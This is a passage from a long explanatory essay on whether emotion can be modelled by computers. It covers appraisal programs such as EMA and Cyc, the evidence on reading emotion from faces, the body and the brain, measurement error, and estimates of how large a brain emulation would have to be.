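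Marsella and Gratch illustrated the loop with an incident from a study of gestures. While they were filming actors, a pigeon flew in through the window. In 2.6 seconds, one actor, who was holding an umbrella, appeared to go through surprise, fear, readiness to hit the bird, relief, and concern for the bird.

The simulation starts with an unexplained sound, which produces surprise, and the character copes by looking for the source. It sees a bird approaching and infers that the bird may attack. Injury is undesirable and the bird is too close to hit, so control is low and the emotion is fear. The character backs away, which happens to put the bird within range of the umbrella. Control rises, fear turns into anger, and the character plans to strike. When the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair, the threat disappears and the character goes to help.

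EMA reproduced the sequence well, except that it produced anger when the bird was in trouble, while the video suggested something closer to empathy. Marsella and Gratch thought a few more rules about concern for others would fix this, and they may well have been right.

Most of the work was preparation. The researchers described the scene to EMA with eight propositions, such as whether the umbrella was raised, and seven actions, along with what the actor wanted and how many milliseconds each effect took. EMA could not work out a bird's intentions, so they wrote a special rule to let it infer that the bird might attack. They called the description their best guess at what was in the actor's mind. They had seen the video before they wrote it, so the match shows that EMA can represent such an episode but is poor evidence that it could have predicted one.

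### Testing the rules against people

For an earlier test, reported in *Evaluating a General Model of Emotional Appraisal and Coping* (2004), Gratch and Marsella used situations that outsiders had written for a clinical questionnaire. People answering it imagine a stressful situation and then learn how it develops. Each situation involves either a loss that has happened but might be reversible or a loss that is approaching. The researchers drew nine trends from the questionnaire's profile of how healthy adults usually respond.

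The researchers encoded the first kind as a friend moving away, with joining a club as the possible remedy. They gave the remedy a 66% chance of success at first, 33% after some time had passed, and finally 0% or 100%. EMA matched seven of the nine trends, one of which the researchers had built into the set-up, and partly matched the other two. As control declined, for example, it moved from making plans to distancing itself from the goal, as people do. But it produced more sadness over the reversible loss than over the approaching loss, while people report the opposite. This version of EMA used the OCC theory's "distress" to represent sadness, and it was a poor stand-in.

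Gratch and Marsella tested aggregate predictions, and they acknowledged that a trend across many people may not fit any one person well. They suggested a harder test, which would give the program one person's goals and expectations and check whether its answers matched that person's.

The same paper reports a small experiment on whether animated characters can influence people. Nineteen volunteers watched a lieutenant and a sergeant argue about dividing their forces while virtual soldiers stood nearby. 78% of viewers agreed with the sergeant when the soldiers' nods and expressions favoured him, compared with 33% when they favoured the lieutenant. The researchers had edited the soldiers' reactions by hand, so the effect did not depend on EMA's emotion calculations.

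By 2009 there were enough such programs for their formulas to conflict. Suppose a player's chance of winning a game rises from 50% to 75% and then to 85%. If a program bases hope on the chance itself, hope grows at both steps, but if it bases hope on the latest change, hope is weaker after the second step than after the first. Gratch, Marsella, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, tested the formulas on people playing the board game Battleship for $10. Each player's opponent secretly worked for the researchers and could win or lose on purpose by watching the player's board through a hidden camera. At the start, middle and end of the game, players rated their emotions, how much they wanted to win and how likely they thought they were to win.

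The best formula multiplied the last two ratings:

intensity = a × U^p × P^q + b

Here U is how much the player wants to win, and P is the chance of winning or, for fear and sadness, the chance of losing. The researchers chose a, b, p and q separately for each emotion to fit the data. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in average joy, 83% for sadness, 92% for fear and 93% for hope. For sadness, q was about 3, so if b is ignored, a 50% chance of losing produced about an eighth as much sadness as certain defeat. Several rival formulas were less accurate than always guessing the overall average.

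These figures are impressive for one line of arithmetic, but they describe averages. The researchers sorted 101 players into four groups by how much they wanted to win, and fitted the formula to each group's average at five stages from defeat to victory. That gave about twenty points per emotion, fitted with four adjustable numbers. Averaging removes most of the differences between players, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the formula would predict one player's hope. The players also did the appraising themselves, by reporting what they wanted and expected, and the formula only combined their answers.

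The researchers used the same games to check some of EMA's coping rules. Losing players came to care less about winning, as EMA predicted, and seemed to try less hard. But EMA's rule for wishful thinking failed, because players who badly wanted to win did not overrate their chances when they were losing.

### Common sense by hand

The emotion rules in these programs are short, and when they were wrong, as with sadness or the pigeon, the researchers could usually see what to change. One reason they are short comes from appraisal theory. As Gratch, Cheng and Marsella describe the theory in *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis*, different situations produce the same emotion if and only if people appraise them in the same way. If so, a rule about undesirable events covers pigeons, colleagues and board games without mentioning any of them.

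A program still needs a way to connect the pigeon to the word "undesirable", which the short rules don't provide. The Affective Reasoner, an OCC program from the early 1990s, needed special rules for each subject, such as a rule that a goal in a football match is desirable if you support the team that scored. EMA replaced many such rules with general reasoning about plans, but a programmer still had to describe the possible events and what would cause them. For Anna's meeting, the description would have to include background knowledge that people use without noticing: that managers influence promotions, that an unsigned slide is taken to be the presenter's own work, that a word of thanks at the end might have put things right, and that colleagues sometimes agree beforehand who will speak.

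Modelling 2.6 seconds of the pigeon example took fifteen propositions and actions, and a waking day has more than 20,000 stretches of that length. Multiplying the two numbers would repeat the mistake of counting situations, because most moments draw on the same knowledge as earlier ones. The only way to find out how much knowledge an open-ended day needs is to try to write it down.

The largest attempt to give a program common sense is Cyc, a project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. Lenat believed that programs failed because they lacked facts too obvious to appear in any encyclopaedia, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. His staff wrote these facts in a formal logic, from which the program could draw conclusions. They also faced the problem of context that Dreyfus had raised. "There are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire" contradict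 each other unless the second is confined to fiction, so the staff divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts, each of which was supposed to be consistent within itself.

In one of Lenat's demonstrations, Cyc in effect made an appraisal. Asked for a picture of someone smiling, it could find a photograph captioned only as a man helping his daughter take her first step. It reasoned from entries that parents love their children, that a first step is a milestone, that people are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone, and that happy people smile. Only the last two are about emotion, and they also apply to graduations and weddings. The first two are general knowledge about families and babies, and general knowledge was the part that kept growing.

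In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, it held roughly 30 million statements, after about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is three times as many statements as Minsky guessed great intelligence would need, even after a doubter multiplies his guess by ten, and two-thirds of the labour Turing had allowed for his sixty programmers. The counts are not strictly comparable, because a single statement in Cyc may be a trivial fact or a far-reaching rule. But Lenat's and Minsky's forecasts were still far too low, since Cyc passed them and lacked the common sense that many rules or facts were expected to provide.

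Cyc found paying users in medicine, government and other fields, mostly for tasks where experts could add the specialised knowledge each one needed. It did not become able to follow an ordinary story about an ordinary day. Lenat had expected that after a period of hand entry Cyc would know enough to read books and learn the rest with only occasional help, but the hand entry never ended. Missing facts were probably not the only cause, since drawing conclusions from so many statements was slow and turning English into logic was also hard. Forty years of work is strong evidence of a practical barrier to entering common sense by hand, but much weaker evidence about machines that acquire their knowledge in some other way, as Turing had wanted his child machine to do.

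## Measuring what people feel, 1978 to 2026

A machine that learns about emotion from examples, as Turing wanted, needs examples that record what people felt. The first premise of the argument from complexity is that many of the relevant variables can only be measured poorly. Researchers have four main sources of data: facial movements, bodily changes, brain activity and people's own reports. Nobody has yet found a way to infer a person's emotion from any of the first three with much confidence, and self-report has its own problems.

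### Reading faces

The standard tool for describing a face is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a list of small movements that Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. Each movement, or action unit, has a number and corresponds roughly to one muscle or group of muscles. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A coder watches a video and notes which units occur and how strongly. Coders train for many weeks and work slowly, but *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that experts agree well, with reliability for single units approaching 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

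FACS describes facial movements and names no emotions. The theory of basic emotions, which Ekman also championed, links those movements to feelings. It holds that a few emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each have a typical expression that people everywhere share. The expression for anger is lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, and tightened lower eyelids and lips. The expression for happiness is raised cheeks and lip corners, which psychologists call a Duchenne smile. The theory allows for variation, since people hide their feelings or follow local manners, but it holds that a core pattern distinguishes each emotion from the others.

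If the theory were right, a camera could measure emotion. By 2019 several companies, including Microsoft and Picard's company Affectiva, said they could measure it this way. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, then reviewed the evidence with four colleagues, including Stacy Marsella, who had helped to build EMA.

Their main figures came from a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 76 studies covering 4,487 people. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% for single emotions. The intensity of the expression had an average correlation of 0.31 with the measured emotion, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett said that angry people scowl about 25% of the time.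 The rest of the time, they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp.

Happiness is no easier to see outside the laboratory. Only eight of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match produced a Duchenne smile, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners produced one. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did.

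Detecting anger from a camera image also requires knowing how often people scowl when they are not angry, for instance because they are concentrating. Most studies did not report this, so some of the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Anna is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 25% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. She then scowls 25 times in anger and 45 times for other reasons. A program that treats every scowl as anger will be wrong about 64% of her scowls. It will also miss the 75 angry moments in which she does not scowl.

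People produce the textbook faces much more readily when asked to. When students from several countries posed the expressions they believed they made, they came closer to the theory's predictions than people in real emotional episodes did, especially for anger, fear and surprise. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the poses may reveal people's stereotypes of emotion more than the faces they usually make. Even the stereotypes vary between cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that the theory assigns to fear as threatening or angry.

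Actors given a detailed situation to play do not closely match the textbook expressions either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used machine learning to look for patterns in photographs of actors portraying 13 kinds of emotion. Only the faces for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately consistent and distinctive. Raters also judged the faces differently when they could read a description of the situation.

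Computers have made it faster to describe facial movements. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs trained on a million images coded photographs taken in ordinary conditions, and accuracy fell below 83%. Even that figure overstates their ability, because most movements are absent from most faces and a program can score well by marking movements absent. The programs scored below 0.65 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed movements against false alarms.

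The reviewers expected such programs to keep improving. But a program that detected every facial movement perfectly would only have automated FACS. It would still have to infer anger from a scowl, and better detection does not change how inconsistently people scowl when they are angry.

### Are the links weak or strong?

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a later version of the meta-analysis behind Barrett's figures. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% if partial expressions counted, and the intensity of the emotion and the expression had a correlation of 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. Researchers who defend a regular link between emotions and facial expressions have interpreted much the same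 numbers quite differently.

A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), uses Durán and Fernández-Dols's results to argue the opposite. It points out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality research. It also objects that their main analyses excluded studies comparing the same person at different moments, and argues that a fuller set of studies would have produced larger effects.

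The two sides disagree less about the data than about what counts as reliable. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotion has something to do with the face, which is what a theory of expression needs. But it accounts for only 9% of the variation (0.30 squared), which is very little help in deciding whether Anna is angry. The objection about comparing people with themselves does matter for prediction, though. If Anna's face moves much less than her sister's, pooling their data blurs a pattern that might be clear in each. A program that had watched Anna for years might do better than these averages suggest.

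Some emotions may not be readable from the face. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, a 2026 paper on the evolution of emotion, lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude among those that appear to lack a distinctive expression. It argues that whether an emotion shows depends on what our ancestors gained or lost by displaying it. Letting your offspring see your fear of a dangerous animal is useful, for example, but there are plausible reasons to hide envy.

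The best evidence for regularity on a large scale comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), by the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner. They used neural networks to find 16 kinds of facial expression, and contexts such as weddings and sporting competitions, in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression was associated with particular contexts, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world.

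This is a real difficulty for the view that faces vary without limit. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, so the study links expressions to occasions, not to feelings. Its results are also aggregates, so an expression can be more common at weddings worldwide and still be absent from most of the guests' faces at any one moment.

### Hearts, sweat and brains

Bodily responses might be a more reliable sign of emotion than facial expressions, since few people can control how much they sweat. The autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat, breathing and sweating, responds to emotional events, and sensors record these responses without relying on anyone's judgement. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of 8,443 people to test whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern.

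Several measures clearly change during emotion. The table below gives their average change from a resting baseline in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Emotion in the study | Heart rate | Brief sweating responses | Breathing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
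| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 | too few studies |
| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.15 | -0.09 |

The sweating responses distinguish emotion from no emotion quite well, but hardly distinguish one emotion from another. Breathing sped up more in anger than in happiness or sadness, so it looks more promising, but the margins of error for anger and fear are wide and overlap, and the anger figure comes from five studies whose results differed greatly. Siegel and colleagues found no single change that was specific to one emotion.

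They then tried combining the measures, because a pattern across several measures can be distinctive even if no single measure is. A program trained to sort the results into the six categories in the table was right 31.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. It did best with anger, correctly labelling 51.7% of cases, but it also often labelled other emotions as anger.

This test is weaker than it looks because most studies had recorded only a few of the measures. More than half of the values were missing, and the researchers filled them in with the kind of algorithm used to recommend films. A complete set of measurements from the same people might reveal patterns that these data could not. On the other hand, the program sorted the average results of studies, in which many individual quirks should have cancelled out, so sorting individual people using the same measures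 would probably be harder.

An earlier review by Sylvia Kreibig is more favourable to bodily signals. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, a paper on detecting anger with a pulse sensor, cites it for the finding that anger changes several measures, such as heart rate, which goes up, in a consistent direction across most of 134 studies. This is compatible with the table, where heart rate also goes up in fear, happiness and sadness. A wristband could reasonably alert Anna when something has stirred her up, but she would have to work out what it was.

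Siegel and colleagues explain the variation by what people do when they are angry. Someone who shouts needs a different supply of blood and oxygen from someone who freezes or cries, so the body prepares for the specific action rather than for anger in general. If so, the signals carry information about that action rather than the emotion researchers had hoped to identify.

Brain scans have also produced mixed results. For decades scientists looked for single regions responsible for single emotions, such as the amygdala for fear and the insula for disgust. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* describes this search as unsuccessful, because both regions are involved but neither is necessary or sufficient for the experience. The researchers looked instead for patterns spread across many networks, including those for attention and memory. Programs can find such patterns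 for anger, fear and other emotions. But according to Barrett and colleagues, the pattern that one study finds for an emotion does not match the pattern that the next study finds. They acknowledge that current instruments may not be sensitive enough. Brain scanners are also hard to use in everyday social settings.

### Asking people

To test whether a scowl or a pulse reveals anger, researchers need some other way to know who is angry, and usually they ask. Barrett and colleagues report that scientists compare facial movements with self-reports more often than with any other measure. But people may have an emotion without noticing it, and some have alexithymia, a difficulty putting feelings into words.

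Many questionnaires do not ask about particular emotions. *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire*, which introduced one that does, explains that the dominant method is to measure broad positive and negative feeling. On such a scale, the angry guest and the sad guest at Anna's party could get the same score. People also differ in how finely they distinguish their feelings. *Emotional Granularity Effects on Event-Related Brain Potentials during Affective Picture Processing* describes people with low "granularity" as those who tend to repeatedly report several pleasant emotions together, such as awe and excitement. Two people who both tick "angry" may therefore mean different things.

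No measurement can settle such cases without relying on human judgement. If Anna's pulse is racing and she reports feeling calm, either the report is wrong or a racing pulse is a poor sign of agitation, and a third measure would need checking in the same way. The inventors of thermometers had a similar problem, since at first they could only compare their instruments with how hot things felt. They solved it with fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, but emotion researchers have not found an equivalent.

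### Twenty-seven emotions or three

Researchers also disagree about how many emotions there are. In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), Cowen and Keltner collected people's reactions to 2,185 short videos chosen to evoke 34 emotions from various theories. Viewers judged which of the 34 they felt. Statistical analysis showed that their answers reliably distinguished 27 kinds of emotion, including admiration, adoration and amusement, and that these kinds shaded gradually into one another.

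Yanting Han and Ralph Adolphs later used the same videos but asked viewers to rate their feelings on 28 continuous scales. They needed only three dimensions to describe most of the variation. Two were familiar, how pleasant the feeling is and how intense or activated it is. The third was new, and they called it generalizability.

*Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gap between 27 dimensions and three to differences in method. Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that was statistically reliable, however little it added, while Han and Adolphs kept only those that explained a good share of the variation in the ratings. Lin and colleagues, who include Han and Adolphs, consider both approaches defensible. Barrett and other critics, however, argue that Cowen and Keltner's method tends to recover the categories the researchers put in.

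Colour, which Lin and colleagues also discuss, shows how both numbers could be right. A screen makes all its colours by mixing three primaries, yet people can reliably tell turquoise from teal. The number of things people can distinguish does not determine the number of variables a model needs to represent them. Lin and colleagues mention an estimate of 34,000 emotional states, but that figure is no better a measure of how hard emotion is to model than the 10,000 facial expressions.

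A small number of dimensions would not make emotion easy to predict, however. Three numbers may be enough to describe how Anna feels, but they may depend on any number of influences, which a behavioural model may need as inputs to predict them.

### What error does to a prediction

Poor measurement lowers the accuracy of any prediction. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for the size of this loss. It uses the reliability of a measurement, the share of its variation that is not error. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation in people's scores is real and 30% is error.

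A correlation is the extent to which two things vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors do not make two measurements vary together any more or less on average, but they spread out the scores and so increase the standard deviations. The top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, and the correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

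Suppose closeness to a friend perfectly determines how much that friend's gossip hurts, so the true correlation is 1. If a researcher measures closeness with a reliability of 0.7 and hurt with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.59. Squaring this gives 0.35, so closeness will seem to account for only 35% of the variation in hurt. The other 65% comes from measurement error, though a critic might attribute it to countless unknown influences.

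The formula can also be reversed to estimate the true correlation. The average correlation between faces and feelings in Barrett's review was 0.31. Suppose that the coding of faces has a reliability of 0.8, close to the figure for single movements, and that the measures of emotion have a reliability of only 0.5. Dividing 0.31 by √(0.8 × 0.5) gives a true correlation of 0.49, which corresponds to 24% of the variation instead of 10%. This estimate is rough because the 0.5 is a guess, but it suggests that measurement error hides a good part of the link between face and feeling and is not the main reason the link is weak.

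Researchers can reduce random error by averaging repeated measurements. If one answer has a reliability of 0.5 and the errors in different answers are independent, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8. In the gossip example, the observed correlation would rise from 0.59 to 0.75, and the share of variation explained from 35% to 56%. Averaging works well for stable things, such as how Anna usually reacts to teasing. It works less well for how she feels at nine o'clock on Saturday, because the feeling changes between questions and repeated questions may themselves annoy her. Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent bias. If Anna always plays down her anger, the average of four answers will be too low by as much as a single answer would be.

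### Missing variables and moving targets

"Poorly measurable" can mean that the measurements are noisy, but it can also mean that nobody recorded the variable that matters. If Anna's reaction depends on a quarrel last week and the questionnaire has no question about quarrels, asking the same questions a hundred times will not help.

The bodily studies probably suffer from this. Siegel and colleagues calculated that about 65% of the variation between results for heart rate in anger was not due to chance, so heart rate really did rise more in some experiments than in others. Known differences in method, such as whether people watched a film or imagined a scene, explained little of the variation in bodily responses. The details of each situation might explain more, but researchers seldom measured or reported them. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer to call such variation "unexplained rather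 than random".

The remedy is to record more, which costs money and intrudes on people's privacy. This is a practical barrier, and possibly a serious one. Even if Denning is right that researchers always leave something out, they can measure how much each addition improves the predictions.

Disagreement about what to measure is harder to resolve, because more data won't settle it. Lin and colleagues point out that rival theories of emotion often describe different things. Ekman's six emotions come from facial expressions, a well-known two-dimensional model comes mainly from the meanings of emotion words, and Cowen and Keltner's 27 come from how viewers sorted their reactions to videos. Even a single questionnaire can mix what people felt with what they think someone in that situation ought to feel. The 42.8% who chose anger for Scherer's imagined party may have included people giving each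 kind of answer.

How much this matters depends on what a program has to predict. Anyone at the party can check whether Anna says she is angry when someone asks, or whether she leaves before midnight, so a program can learn from those answers without a settled theory of emotion. But if her jaw is tight and she insists that she is fine, there is no agreed answer about what she really feels for the program to learn from.

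Barrett and colleagues argue that every measure of emotion rests to some degree on human judgement, so no experiment can confirm independently of that judgement that an emotion is present. Of all the measurement problems, this comes closest to a barrier in principle. If the argument is right, someone could build a complete model of what people feel and have no way to prove it, just as Anna's closest friend could understand what she feels and be unable to prove it.

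## Is the brain too large to program? Estimates since 2005

Even if researchers could measure everything that shapes an emotion, they would still have to turn the measurements into a working program. In 2006 the computer scientist Peter Kassan estimated in the magazine *Skeptic* how large a program for human-level AI would be. His estimate covers everything the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, does, including emotion.

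Kassan put the number of synapses in the cortex, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, at about a thousand trillion. He allowed one line of code for each. Microsoft Windows, probably the largest piece of software anyone had written, had about 40 million lines, so the comparison is:

10^15 ÷ (4 × 10^7) = 25 million

The program Kassan imagined would be 25 million times the size of Windows. Large software projects fail more often than small ones, and he cited an industry expert's figure that about two in three projects of 12.5 million lines fail. He put the chance of finishing the program at "effectively zero". Even at the lowest error rate on record, it would contain about 20 trillion mistakes.

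His estimate of one line per synapse was deliberately low. Neuroscientists had told him that fully describing a single synapse would take between ten thousand and several million numbers.

### Code and data

Kassan conceded that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data for each neuron and synapse, but he called the distinction between program and data "unimportant". That distinction is crucial to inferring from the program's size that the project would fail. Large software projects fail mainly because people have to write the code, and each new line may conflict with something a colleague wrote. Adding data does not cause this problem. For example, a program that looks up telephone numbers needs no more code for a country than for a village.

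Language models show how far apart the two can be. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT has two main files of about 300 lines each. It can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which has 124 million parameters. That is about 200,000 learned numbers for every line of code. Changing three settings produces the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and adds no lines at all. (The 600 lines rely on a much longer general-purpose library, but the library does not grow with the model either.)

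Training a large model on thousands of chips takes far more code. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of its model Kimi K2, which number about a trillion. Even if Moonshot had needed a million lines of code, Kimi K2 would have a million parameters for each line. By Kassan's rule of one line per connection, it would have needed about a trillion lines, 25,000 times as many as Windows, and should not have worked.

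Errors in data also do less harm than errors in code. One wrong character can stop a program from running, but engineers routinely round a model's parameters to save memory, and the model usually works almost as well despite the billions of tiny errors this introduces.

Kassan added that nobody could test such a program. The eye has about 127 million light-sensitive cells, and if each were either on or off, the number of possible inputs would have more than 38 million digits. This is another count of situations, like the 95 trillion at Anna's party. A test doesn't have to cover every situation, just as a driving test doesn't cover every possible view through the windscreen.

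The only part of the estimate that still holds is that the numbers have to come from somewhere. Language models get theirs by training on text, but a model of a particular brain would have to get them by measuring that brain, which is a problem of data rather than programming.

### The complexity brake

Kurzweil predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in *MIT Technology Review* that a "complexity brake" would slow progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation.

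AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers. To get that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to take until after 2045. They thought complexity would slow AI research as well as brain science, and that even duplicating a brain would require a good understanding of how its parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their comparison to simulating a bird's flight, which would take more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy.

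This argument is about a date, so the barrier is practical. AI Impacts considered it inconclusive because it offers no measure of progress. No one can tell whether research will reach its goal by a particular year just from knowing that it is slow and has far to go.

The complexity brake has held up better for understanding brains than for building AI. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, a Spanish feature on brain mapping, makes much the same observation as Allen and Greaves: as the maps grow, so does the evidence that understanding a brain takes far more than mapping it. But AI has depended less on explanation than Allen and Greaves assumed. Engineers built language models without a theory of how people understand a sentence, and they still only partly understand how the models do it.

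Boden's pessimism in her 2016 interview with Oxford University Press rested on a similar assumption. She expected huge increases in computing power and storage, but said they would not be enough without "powerful ideas" and a complete theory of human psychology.

Boden's best example of progress on emotion was MINDER, a program that models some aspects of anxiety. It simulates a nursemaid who has to feed several babies, watch them and keep them from falling into ditches, although she has only two hands and cannot predict what the babies will do. The program sorts her goals by whether they are urgent, whether she can ignore them and whether she can return to them later. This is a more developed version of Simon's interrupt. Boden thought most other emotion programs were theoretically shallow.

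Her pessimism would be justified if AI had to wait for a theory that covered all of psychology in this way. She also observed that every successful AI system of the time was narrow, and she thought general intelligence was nowhere near. A language model now translates, writes programs and gives advice with a single network, though nobody first worked out a theory of how people do these things.

### Fifty million bytes

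Kurzweil thought his critics overestimated how much design a brain needs. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was criticising. Kurzweil's argument about size had come up a year earlier, in a dispute with the biologist PZ Myers. The neurologist Steven Novella quotes it in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

The human genome takes about 800 million bytes to store. Kurzweil said that it is so repetitive that it can be compressed to about 50 million bytes without losing information. He argued that this limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. The brain is repetitive too. He said that the cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

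At 40 characters a line, fifty million bytes would make a program of 1.25 million lines, about a thirtieth of the size of Windows. Recording Kassan's thousand trillion synapses at eight bytes each would take 160 million times as much space. If Kurzweil was right, almost all of the detail in an adult brain comes from somewhere other than its initial design.

Novella replied that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The genome provides a process for building a brain, and that process depends on input at every stage. The visual cortex needs things to see, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear speech. He also objected that the repeated modules are not copies in any useful sense, because each has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

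These objections are correct, but they concern how much an adult brain contains, while Kassan was estimating how much someone would have to write. What a child learns from experience does not have to be written by anyone. Turing's child machine relied on this, combining a short program with a long education.

The genome reply has a different weakness, closer to Myers's point about proteins. Fifty million bytes are enough to specify a brain only because the chemistry of folding and interacting proteins in living cells turns the sequence into tissue. A programmer who wanted to grow a brain from a genome would have to reproduce that chemistry as well. The chemistry is the same in every cell, so the program would not get longer with the number of synapses, but nobody knows how to write it. Kurzweil himself agreed that researchers would have to study the brain, not the genome, to find out how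 it works.

The reply also does little to help predict how Anna will react. Identical twins have almost the same genome but may react quite differently to the same remark.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain that has already grown, which avoids the problem of growing one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Sandberg and Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out what this would require.

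A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal steps that produce the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain whatever trace the memory had left in the brain.

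To emulate a brain, technicians would preserve it after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses and estimate their properties. A computer would then calculate each neuron's response to its inputs from moment to moment, while a simulated body and surroundings supplied sensations and responded to the emulated brain's signals to move.

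None of these steps requires a list of the causes of emotion. If a guest at the party was often mocked at school, those years changed the guest's brain, and an accurate copy would include the changes. It would react to an overheard remark much as the guest would, even if its makers did not know why. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation needs a good understanding of the brain's parts but little understanding of the whole. If they are right, this route does not require Boden's complete theory of psychology.

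Sandberg and Bostrom's plan assumes what they called scale separation: below some level of detail, the small parts affect the large ones only in ways that a simpler description can capture. A computer chip has this property, so a program can emulate its logic without tracking the electrons, but in turbulent water, predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones. They acknowledged that emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like turbulence in this respect. A lack of scale separation could be a much more serious obstacle than the number of synapses, but only experiments can show whether the brain has this problem.

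Even a faithful copy might poorly predict what an individual will do. A network of just three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore required only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original. An emulation of Anna could meet this standard even if it were furious on an evening when the real Anna laughed.

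The apparent consensus at a 2007 workshop in Oxford was that emulation would need one of the three levels of detail in the table below. The roadmap also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough processing power. The earlier dates assume that computers improve as fast as supercomputers had, and the later dates assume the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| What the emulation keeps track of | Storage, in terabytes | Operations per second | Affordable for $1 million |
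| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also currents, voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |

The storage figures are modest by the standards of a modern data centre, but the processing figures are much less certain. In the first row, the roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and a thousand updates a second, which multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. That tenfold difference is small compared with the disagreement among experts. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) lists estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain that range from 10^12 operations a second, which a good laptop can manage, to 10^28, which is more than all the world's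 computers together could manage.

The most optimistic date has proved wrong. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 operations a second on the standard test. It cost about $600 million.

### What researchers had mapped by late 2026

Kassan pointed out in 2006 that nobody had modelled even the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of the worm now reproduce some of its basic behaviour by combining its neurons with a simulated body and environment.

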